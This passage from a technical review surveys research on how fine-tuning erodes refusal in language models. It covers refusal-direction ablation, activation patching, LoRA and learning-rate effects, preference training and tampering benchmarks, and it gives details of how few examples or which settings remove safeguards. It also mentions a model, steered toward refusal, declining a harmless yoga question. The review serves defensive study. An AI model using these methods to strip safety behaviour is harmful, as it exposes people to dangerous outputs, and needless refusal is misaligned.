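A shared internal signal for refusal would explain the carry-over. As a model processes a prompt, each layer updates a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations for a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted:

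$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x)$$

The refusal direction, $r$, is the average of $a(x)$ over the harmful prompts $H$ minus its average over the harmless prompts $N$, where $a(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token position. If the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, $r$ would be (4, 0), because only the first number differs.

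Arditi and colleagues tested the direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing the activations' component along $r$ made the models stop refusing most harmful instructions. Adding $r$ to the activations made them refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

If refusal depends on one direction out of thousands, fine-tuning doesn't have to change much to remove it, and a change learned from five requests will affect every request that relies on the same direction. Lee and colleagues found in *Refusal Localizes* that the damage from short training runs is also concentrated. They fine-tuned four models on harmful examples, changing only the attention matrices, which control how tokens draw on one another. Removing the two largest components of the weight change brought refusal back to between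 76% and 100%, while removing two random components never brought it above 26%. The random components were also smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reviews two papers from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction that represents harmfulness from one that produces refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction remains. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model can't do.

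Removing a direction doesn't always work, either. In *SKIN-DEEP*, it clearly lowered refusal in four of six models, and the direction that worked differed between models. The difference-of-means direction worked for a Qwen model and SOLAR-10.7B, while for Llama the best was the one along which activations varied most. That test erased a direction at only one layer, while Arditi and colleagues erased it at every layer, which probably explains some of the weaker results.

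Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary tasks mixed with examples of refusal and appropriate help. Afterwards, the model largely kept refusing even when they erased its own refusal direction, measured at one fixed layer. Lee and colleagues wrote the original refusal direction back into the activations of a damaged Llama model but recovered little refusal. The damage must therefore include more than the loss of that direction.

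This account only partly explains the effect of harmless data. It would apply if the harmless examples activated the refusal signal and training then weakened it, as might happen with requests that the model refuses by mistake. But it doesn't obviously explain why 100 random Alpaca examples should disturb the signal.

### Recognition without refusal

Fine-tuning could remove refusal by destroying the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could leave that ability intact but stop it from affecting the answer. Lee and colleagues tested which happens with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and gives each prompt a score. They trained the probe on the original model, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to the same prompts in the fine-tuned model.

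They used two measures of how well the probe still worked. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. Accuracy is the share of prompts on the correct side of a fixed threshold. In this invented example, fine-tuning lowers every score by 5:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 4.5 |
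|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9, 8, 7, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 75% |
| After | 4, 3, 2, −1 | 0, −2, −3, −4 | 0.94 | 50% |

The harmful prompt scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs both before and after, so the AUROC doesn't change. But every score is now below the threshold, so the probe labels all eight prompts harmless.

Something similar happened in the real models. Lee and colleagues ran the probe at four depths in six models, with three training runs of 100 harmful examples each. Across the 72 combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. Accuracy at the old threshold was at most 0.60 in 49 of them, and generally lowest where the scores had moved furthest. The ranking of prompts had mostly survived, but the scores had moved past the threshold that used to separate the two groups.

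Recognition of harmful prompts comes mostly from pretraining, so finding it in a damaged model doesn't show that alignment training is still intact. In the control experiment, three pretrained models separated the same prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their aligned versions. Some of this recognition may come from vocabulary alone, since a classifier that used only which words a prompt contained reached an AUROC of about 0.84.

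A probe shows only that the information is present, so Lee and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran the original and the damaged model on the same text and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, throughout the prompt and the answer. The layers above kept their damaged weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests, while patching at layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%. The layers above 15 could evidently still produce refusals when they received the original model's activations.

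However, when the researchers held layers 0 to 17 fixed and repeated the training, the model still lost its refusals, and the point at which patching worked moved up to layer 27 or 28. Layer 15 is therefore where one training run did its damage, not where refusal is located, and another run can do equivalent damage elsewhere.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar view from harmless data. They decoded the activations at each layer into scores for refusal words and compliance words. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal scores still rose through the network, but the compliance scores rose earlier and further. In their own patching test, replacing the last layer's activations with the original model's restored 96.9% of the original margin between the two scores. This figure means little on its own, because the last layer's activations almost fully determine the next word, so replacing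 them comes close to substituting the original model's answer. Lee and colleagues use the same replacement as their upper limit.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found smaller effects in earlier layers, with no jump halfway up. They replaced activations at only one token position, so the upper layers could still use damaged activations from the rest of the prompt. They also used full fine-tuning, whereas Lee and colleagues trained LoRA matrices. Either difference in method could explain why the damage appears later in the network, but neither group tried the other's method.

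Fine-tuning can erode refusal without removing the model's ability to recognize harmful requests, which helps explain why so little training is needed and why the damage is easy to reverse. After Guo and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on 100 harmless examples, ten refusal examples brought the harmfulness rate back to 0% in both. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusal examples did the same. Llama's scores on general ability tests stayed broadly stable, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

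### The shape of the loss

The remaining explanations concern how a model's behaviour changes as its weights move. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of aligned models. Refusal was almost unaffected within a certain distance of the original weights, a region they called the safety basin, and collapsed abruptly beyond it. This fits cases where refusal holds for a while and then gives way, as it did when Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly. But training moves the weights in directions that are far from random, and the random changes don't show how large the basin is in those directions.

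Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of those directions. They approximate the loss of a safety behaviour, after a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, as

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F \, \Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sharply the model's probabilities change as its weights move in each direction. Springer and colleagues measured it on safe answers and found that a few directions account for most of the change. Fine-tuning should therefore do much harm to safety only if it moves the weights along those directions.

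Harmless training ought then to be quite safe. If refusal depended on 10 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, a random change would put only about one part in 800 million of its squared length into them. Springer and colleagues argue that training drifts into them anyway, because its path curves. After a short training time $t$, the change in the weights is approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

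where $g$ is the gradient at the start and $\nabla g$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if $g$ has almost no component along the sensitive directions, the second term can have one. The drift along them then grows with $t^2$, and since the damage grows with the square of the drift, it grows with $t^4$. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by about 16. This would make refusal seem stable at first and then fail suddenly.

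For harmful data, the theory predicts that the gradient points along the sensitive directions from the start, so the damage grows with $t^2$ and quadruples when the time doubles. In the run described above on 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate had risen by 20.9 points after two steps and 74.9 after four, a factor of 3.6. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the theory, because a harmfulness rate is not the quantity in the formula and many other curves would fit two points.

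Springer and colleagues' experiments test only parts of the theory. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. These are the results for full fine-tuning:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of chat conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
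| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected for resembling harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful data | 3.98 | 4.51 |

They then measured how much each run's weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. The overlap was larger for the damaging datasets, except for the selected Alpaca examples. For LoRA, the overlap did not track harmfulness. The measure also describes only the final weight change, while the central claim is about how fast the weights changed. Testing the fourth-power law would require measuring the curvature term during training, which they say still takes too much compute.

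The paper also calls the loss of alignment inevitable under its conditions, but its own results don't support that as a general rule. With LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 whether it was trained on the summaries or the maths problems, slightly below its starting score. Either the conditions didn't hold in those runs or the drift was too small to matter.

Guo and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that harmless data erodes refusal only when its gradients resemble those of harmful data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. The harmfulness rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Resemblance to harmful data increases the harm, but refusal can collapse without it, as a theory of curving paths would predict.

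Their measurements of sharpness are harder to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' view that alignment lies in sharply curved directions. Extra refusal training made the loss roughly a hundred times flatter in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased its sharpness in one matrix of the final layer by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for a science task. Flatness may largely reflect confidence, because a model that already gives refusals a probability near one has tiny gradients on them, regardless of what would happen if its weights moved further. The version with 256 extra refusal examples started at 0% harmful answers but reached 85.7% after harmless training, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary model.

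### Recovery in later epochs

None of these accounts predicts that refusal will return while a model is still training on harmless data. The fourth-power law holds only briefly at the start of training. A model could re-enter the safety basin, but the basin picture doesn't explain why training would move it back there. If the model can still recognize harmful requests, refusal can recover, as the ten refusal examples showed, but harmless data without refusals provides no comparable training signal.

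Some apparent recoveries of refusal may be losses of ability. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned six versions of Llama and Qwen on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples in separate runs. In five of the six, the harmfulness rate was lower after 5,000 examples than after 100. For the ordinary Llama model, it was 71.2% compared with 75.4%. But that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 68.6% before training to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model this impaired will write fewer useful harmful answers even when it doesn't refuse.

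That can't fully explain the falls in harmfulness that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw, because accuracy on the training task was generally highest at the end of their runs. Early training may shift the model towards answering everything, and later training may then tie the new behaviour more closely to the kind of request in the dataset, but this hasn't been tested. A team that sees harmfulness fall in later epochs can check whether the model is recovering its refusals or losing ability. If it is recovering, its refusal rate should climb back towards the starting value. If it is losing ability, harmful answers will become rarer while refusals stay rare, and its scores on ordinary tasks will probably drop.

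## LoRA, full fine-tuning and training settings

LoRA trains only a small fraction of the parameters that full fine-tuning does, but the evidence doesn't suggest that this leaves refusal mostly intact. Among the studies that trained the same model on the same data both ways, LoRA damaged refusal more than full fine-tuning in one, less in another and about the same in a third. Differences in learning rate may explain much of that disagreement, and learning rate also has a large effect within each method.

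### The same data, trained both ways

Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on several small harmless datasets, once with each method. They then sampled five answers from each model, at a temperature of 1.0, to each of the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark from the group that ran the 2023 experiments. GPT-5 mini labelled the answers. Before fine-tuning, the model's harmfulness rate was 11.3%.

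| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmless preference pairs | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Harmless examples that give the model a new persona | 23.7% | 64.0% |
| Ten harmless questions with ordinary answers | 3.7% | 10.0% |

LoRA produced the higher rate in every row, but only the first two rows show erosion of refusal. The gaps in those rows are 21 and 40 points, and Fraser and colleagues found that repeating a training run could move a harmfulness score by nine points. In the last row, both rates are below the starting model's 11.3%, so neither run made the model more harmful.

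Springer and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. Their Llama-3.2-3B model became more harmful after full fine-tuning on chat summaries or maths problems, but LoRA training on the same data barely changed how harmful it was.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, found little difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained five models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs, using two protective methods that penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. LoRA gave a lower harmfulness rate than full fine-tuning in six of the ten combinations of model and method, a higher rate in three and the same rate in one. The largest gap was 3.7 percentage points, or 11 answers out of 300.

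That result doesn't show how the two methods compare without protection, because a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point limits how much they can differ. Removing the protection wouldn't have helped at this dose, since plain fine-tuning on the same 300 examples brought all five models to a harmfulness rate of 96% to 97%, and two methods that both end near 100% look identical. A useful comparison needs a dose that erodes refusal only partly.

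*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports in its abstract that a model's loss on harmful content keeps the same shape after fine-tuning, whichever method is used. This fits the view that the choice of method matters less than it seems.

### Why the learning rates rarely match

LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, for a reason that follows from its formula. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix $W$. A plain gradient step at learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by $-\eta G$. LoRA adds the product $BA$ to $W$ and starts with $B$ at zero, so the gradient for $A$, which is $B^{\top}G$, is zero as well. Only $B$ moves in the first step, by $-\eta\, G A^{\top}$, and the combined matrix changes by

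$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G A^{\top} A$$

If the starting values in $A$ are random with variance $\sigma^2$, $A^{\top}A$ is on average $r\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, where $r$ is the rank. A common choice for a matrix with 4,096 columns is $\sigma^2 = 1/(3 \times 4{,}096)$. At rank 8, this makes the first LoRA step on average about 1,500 times smaller than the full fine-tuning step at the same learning rate. The AdamW optimiser, which rescales each step, narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

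*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), a study of training models to refuse, used a learning rate of 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA. It explains that a high rate in full fine-tuning made the model forget what it knew, while a low rate in LoRA slowed learning. Such a tenfold difference is normal practice, so comparing the two methods at the same learning rate tests something different from comparing each at a rate that suits it.

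Yoon and colleagues list one learning rate for their open-weight models, 0.00001, with a batch size of 1 and a single epoch. They don't list a separate learning rate for LoRA or the LoRA rank. At those settings, ten examples make ten gradient steps, which should hardly change the model under LoRA, so it would be surprising if LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning. The LoRA runs may well have used a higher learning rate or more steps, in which case the table's comparison of the two methods also reflects that difference in settings.

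The best evidence of how much training settings matter comes from classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, a skill related to refusal but distinct from it. In the first test in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by about two points, and the result was inconclusive. The researchers then chose the best learning rate for each method on separate data and trained each one 15 times. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from zero to 0.75 points in LoRA's favour, narrow enough to call the methods equivalent within one point. The standard deviation between LoRA runs also fell from 1.99 points to 0.65.

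If a badly chosen learning rate can create a two-point gap in a classifier, it could easily create a large one in refusal. A team that wants to compare the methods for its own project should tune each one to do the intended task as well as it can before measuring refusal, so that the comparison reflects the model the team would deploy.

### Rank and adapted layers

Teams have little reason to expect a lower LoRA rank to protect refusal, because the damage fits into very few dimensions. When Lee and colleagues removed two components of a LoRA weight change, refusal mostly returned, and an update of rank 4 or 8 has room for two components. Lee's and Bowen's groups both trained at rank 16, far below the thousands of dimensions in the original matrices, and refusal still collapsed or weakened.

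Experiments that vary only the rank are harder to interpret than they look. In the formula above, the average size of the first step grows in proportion to $r$. Many implementations also multiply $BA$ by a scaling factor, $\alpha/r$, with $\alpha$ set by the user. The factor enters the step twice, so the average size becomes proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{r^2} \times r = \frac{\alpha^2}{r}$$

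Raising the rank from 8 to 64 makes the first step eight times smaller if $\alpha$ is fixed, and eight times larger if the scaling factor is removed. If a test shows more erosion at one rank, the cause may therefore be a larger step rather than the rank itself. Researchers would need to retune the learning rate at every rank to tell the two apart.

Restricting LoRA to some layers doesn't reliably preserve refusal either. Lee and colleagues found that a Llama model lost its refusals even with more than half of its layers frozen, and in several of their experiments, adapting only the attention matrices was enough to remove refusal. The same should hold for other methods that train few weights, such as small added layers or trained prompt vectors, though this is an inference from the LoRA results.

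### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

The learning rate sets the step size, and the batch size and number of epochs set the number of steps. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far any weight can move. This product is useful for comparing full fine-tuning runs on the same data.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, using the official recipe for their main run. They then raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size from 128 to 64, 32 and 16. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to higher harmfulness rates, and the researchers suggest that larger, less stable updates move the model further from its alignment. The run with the highest learning rate and smallest batch size took eight times as many steps as the main run,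 each two and a half times as large, so its weights could move about 20 times as far.

Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern with the outliers they picked from Dolly, which are harmless examples that do unusual damage. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005, so they suggest a lower learning rate as a simple protection. Harmfulness was highest at batch sizes of 10 to 20, so reducing the batch size did not always increase it.

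Comparisons between datasets are another matter. The distance that the weights could travel says very little about how much refusal a model loses when the data differ, as these three full fine-tuning runs show:

| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten harmful examples | 0.00005 | 5 | 0.00025 | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.00002 | about 400 | 0.008 | 16.1% |
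| Llama-3.1-8B, ten harmless preference pairs | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.0001 | 63.3% |

The tests and judges also differ between the first two rows and the last, and the step count in the last row is calculated from the settings Yoon and colleagues reported. Even so, the run whose weights could have moved furthest did the least damage. Gentle settings reduce the harm a given dataset does, but they can't make up for a dataset that trains directly against refusal.

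The effect of extra epochs depends on whether the early ones have already removed refusal. With 100 harmful examples, Qi and colleagues found that the number of epochs made little difference. It mattered much more with ten examples that contained no harmful text but gave the model an obedient persona:

| Starting model | Before | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
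| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

A safety test after three epochs would have made the GPT model look only slightly damaged. Most of the damage to the Llama model had occurred by then, after only three gradient steps.

### Is the damage from harmless data mostly bad optimisation?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause most of the damage to safety that researchers had blamed on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before updating the weights, which imitates a larger batch on hardware that can't hold one. For example, accumulating over 20 batches of 16 has nearly the same effect as using one batch of 320.

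Their best settings cut the share of unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62%, which correspond to 83 and 24 answers out of 520 harmful requests, the length of AdvBench. Larger batches, more gradient accumulation and lower learning rates all helped, and the researchers added epochs to the slower runs so that the models still had time to learn. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the unsafe share stayed high regardless of training length. At a lower rate, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with longer training, with no loss on MT-Bench, the test of general conversation. The researchers explain these results with the safety basin, the region around the original weights in which refusal holds. On this view, small batches and large steps push the model out of the basin early, while larger batches and smaller steps keep it inside.

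#### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues then went a step further and kept a running average of the weights during training. After each gradient step, the software updates the average:

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \mu\, \bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\, \theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, $\bar{\theta}_t$ for the average, and $\mu$ for a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average changes. Training continues on $\theta_t$ as usual, and the team deploys the average. If the average starts at the original weights $\theta_0$, then after $T$ steps it equals

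$$\bar{\theta}_T = \mu^{T}\theta_0 + (1-\mu)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu^{T-t}\theta_t$$

The first term shows how much of the starting model remains. After 400 steps, the original weights make up 1.8% of the average with $\mu$ at 0.99 and 67% with $\mu$ at 0.999. Averaging also smooths out jumps between steps. Kim and colleagues report that averaging reduced the unsafe share to about 3% without any refusal examples in the training data.

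Part of that gain may come from training less. If the weights moved in a straight line at a constant speed, an average with $\mu$ at 0.99 would lag about 99 steps behind them, and deploying it would be the same as stopping about 99 steps earlier. To show that averaging does more than this, a study would have to compare the averaged model with an earlier checkpoint of the same model that does the task equally well.

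#### How strong the evidence is

The weakest part of the case is the test of usefulness. Kim and colleagues judge whether a model has learned its task by its MT-Bench score, which was 3.88 out of 10 after training on Dolly. Guan and colleagues measured 5.40 for Llama-2-7b-Chat before any fine-tuning. The judges may differ, but if the scores are even roughly comparable, fine-tuning made the model worse on the test used to show that it had learned. On that test, a run that barely changes the model scores well on both usefulness and safety. A company that fine-tunes on its own documents needs the model to learn a new skill, and testing that skill would show whether the gentle settings had taught it.

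The share of responses counted as unsafe also depends on a text rule that looks for refusal phrases, so the true rates may be lower both before and after tuning. If the researchers picked the best of many settings by its score on the same test requests, that setting will look somewhat better than it is.

Kim and colleagues' own results show that the choice of data can matter more than the settings. They trained on samples of 15,000 and 50,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction collection. The unsafe share was 0% after the smaller sample and 0.19% after the larger, compared with 15.96% for Dolly and 18.46% for Alpaca. The ORCA models' MT-Bench scores were at least close to the Alpaca model's. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembled safety training data more than the other datasets did, but the similarity was so low for all of them that they doubt it explains the gap. Counting the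 refusals in each dataset would be a sensible next check.

The usual objection to Kim and colleagues' argument is that Qi and colleagues followed the official recipe and still saw harmfulness rates of 12% to 19% after harmless training. Kim and colleagues could answer that the recipe was still too aggressive. A stronger objection is that Yoon and colleagues reached 63.3% with full fine-tuning on ten harmless examples, at half the recipe's learning rate according to their stated settings.

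Other results support Kim and colleagues' findings. Goel and colleagues trained their five models on the maths problems of GSM8K at a learning rate of 0.0001 for 20 epochs, four times as many as Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The table shows each model's accuracy on new maths problems and its harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI.

| Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
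|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.7% | 65.8% | 1.4% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 73.6% | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6% | 62.8% | 5.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2% | 74.1% | 4.1% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 66.6% | 8.7% | 14.0% |

Four of the five models got worse at the kind of problem they had trained on, so no team would deploy them. Phi-3.5-mini, which lost the most accuracy, also became the most harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same dataset and kept the version that did the maths best, harmfulness rose by only 1.8 points. One model also lost most of its general knowledge when Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned it on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Some of the most alarming results for harmless data therefore come from runs that also damaged the model in other ways.

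If fine-tuning makes the model worse at the task it's being trained on, the settings are too aggressive, and a lower learning rate, a larger effective batch or fewer epochs will probably improve both task performance and refusal. But good task performance doesn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ten harmless preference pairs. Its GSM8K score barely changed, from 80.0% to 80.4%, while its harmfulness rate rose to 70.2%.

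#### Beyond harmless data

Kim and colleagues define the problem as training on harmless examples, and their argument weakens quickly once the data include harmful ones. Losing refusal is a side effect of training on harmless data, so a model might learn the task without it. When harmful examples are present, training also rewards complying with harmful requests, so a run gentle enough to preserve refusal would have to leave those examples unlearned.

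Goel and colleagues mixed harmful examples into Alpaca and fine-tuned the same five models at their usual settings. When harmful examples made up 1% of the data, the harmfulness rate ended between 70% and 93%. Raising the share to 9% changed it little. They didn't repeat this with much gentler plain training, so a lower learning rate might have reduced the damage, but it isn't safe to assume so.

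The learning rate matters even when a team adds protection. Of the two methods Goel and colleagues compared, the one that applies a fixed penalty to changes in the first few words of an answer failed sharply at higher learning rates. *AsFT* (2025) tested two protections that add safety examples to the training data and found that they worked well only in a narrow range of learning rates, with harmful answers rising quickly outside it. A team that changes the learning rate therefore needs to test its protection again.

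### Supervised, preference and reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence so far concerns supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse answer in each pair. Write $m$ for that gap in the model being trained, $\log p(\text{better}) - \log p(\text{worse})$, and $m_0$ for the same gap in the starting model. The loss is

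$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_0)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. Only the gap counts, so training can lower the loss by making the better answer more likely or the worse one less likely. If the model would already give the better answer, the first route has little room. An opening word with a probability of 0.9 can add at most 0.1 to the gap, because a log probability can't rise above zero, while the worse answer's can keep falling.

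This is a problem for teams that use preference pairs to reduce over-refusal, because the answers they mark as worse are refusals. Yoon and colleagues found that the loss on refusals to harmful requests that weren't in the training data rose together with the loss on the worse answers in the training pairs. The model was therefore becoming less likely to refuse in general.

DPO also did more damage than supervised training on the same harmless prompts. With full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, it produced a harmfulness rate of 63.3%, compared with 23.7% for supervised training on the persona data and 3.7% on the ordinary answers. The training targets differed as well as the objective, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, but gradient measurements give some evidence that DPO itself contributed. Yoon and colleagues measured how closely each method's update pointed towards answering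 harmful requests, on a scale from −1 to 1, and found 0.16 for DPO and 0.07 for a supervised alternative. The corresponding figures for refusing those requests were −0.14 and 0.01.

Fine-tuning on ten harmless preference pairs raised the harmfulness rates of four OpenAI models from 6–12% to 55–82%. By 2026 OpenAI's service let customers change the batch size and multiply the learning rate, and the researchers trained at several times the default rate. The results therefore show a risk from training settings as well as from preference data. On open-weight models, even one pair caused a substantial rise.

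Reinforcement learning may be safer than supervised fine-tuning for some tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers to problems that software can check, such as maths or code, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* argues that this keeps refusal intact. One plausible reason is that the model trains on its own text, so it has no unfamiliar style of answer to imitate. But the method also penalises drift from the starting model's probabilities, and a similar penalty in supervised training kept Goel and colleagues' models below 10% on openly harmful data. Checkable tasks were also among the least damaging in supervised fine-tuning. Showing that reinforcement learning itself protects refusal would require comparing it with a supervised run on the same problems with the same penalty.

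## Which models and alignment methods keep refusal longest

Every open-weight model that researchers have compared under equal conditions loses most of its refusals after enough harmful fine-tuning. The models differ in how much fine-tuning this takes. A model that keeps refusing relatively long in one study may do poorly in another, so only studies that test several models under the same conditions can rank them.

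### Refusing at the start and continuing to refuse

How often a model refuses before fine-tuning is separate from how much fine-tuning its refusal can withstand, and a study that reports only the rise in harmful answers can confuse the two. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. In *SKIN-DEEP*, harmless training raised its compliance rate by 16 percentage points, from 84% to 100%. Gemma-2-9B's compliance rate rose by 66 points, from 2% to 68%, after 200 examples. Ranking the two models by this rise would favor Mistral, even though it no longer refused any of the harmful requests.

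It is safer to set a minimum starting refusal rate, drop the models that fall below it, and compare the rest by how much fine-tuning it takes for their refusal to collapse. Lee and colleagues did roughly this when they excluded Mistral and applied their 20% cut-off to the other models.

A model's starting refusal rate may still help predict how long refusal lasts. In the experiment with 5 to 100 harmful examples, the two models with the lowest starting rates, Yi-1.5-9B (91% to 93%) and Llama-3.1-8B (92% to 96%), lost their refusals at five examples in every run. The other four started at 97% to 100% and generally lasted longer. A model that already answers one harmful request in 14 probably refuses others by a narrow margin. But this evidence is only suggestive, because it covers six models whose starting rates differ by a few points.

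### Where the rankings of model families disagree

When fine-tuned on harmful data, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B lost their refusals at around ten examples, and Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B somewhere between 10 and 25. In separate runs with 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B still refused 10% to 18% of harmful requests, compared with 1% to 5% for Tulu and at most 2% for Qwen. OLMo-2-7B therefore appears to be the sturdiest of the six models, but it withstood only about 20 more harmful examples than the weakest.

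*SKIN-DEEP* fine-tuned models on harmless data and found a different ranking. Three of its models were also in the harmful-data experiment, and Llama-3.1-8B was the first of the three to lose its refusal in both. Tulu kept refusing longer than Qwen2.5-14B when trained on harmful data, but after five harmless examples Tulu complied with 80% of harmful requests and Qwen with none.

Dongyub Jude Lee and Jungseob Lee led both papers, with several of the same colleagues, so the disagreement isn't between rival laboratories. The two studies used different data, LoRA ranks and judges, and Tulu's figure in *SKIN-DEEP* appears to come from a single run. A model may also resist one kind of fine-tuning data better than another.

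Other studies found hardly any difference between model families. The five models that Asif and Amiri trained on ten harmful examples differed less from one another afterward than repeated runs of a single model sometimes do, and the five that Goel and colleagues trained on 300 had all lost nearly all their refusal. A ranking by dose can only separate models in the narrow range of doses where some have lost their refusal and others haven't.

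### Giving every model the same search

The broadest comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It gave each model the same amount of searching for effective attack settings, rather than the same amount of fine-tuning. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The nine kinds of tampering included harmless fine-tuning, several forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one method that alters the model's internal activations instead of its weights.

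For each combination of model and method, software tried 40 training configurations. The researchers kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 score that Bowen and colleagues also used.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90 in the worst case and averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious methods. These gaps are too small to support much of a ranking by family. Full fine-tuning and LoRA also gave nearly the same results on harmful data, averaging 0.82 and 0.81 across the models.

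The limit on lost ability keeps the search from choosing broken models. Without it, the most harmful configuration for Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

These figures show what someone trying to remove refusal can achieve, since that person can choose the data, the learning rate and the number of steps. They are the highest of 40 noisy results, so a single run would usually score somewhat lower. For a company training on its own harmless data, the harmless methods are more relevant. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to an average of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious ones.

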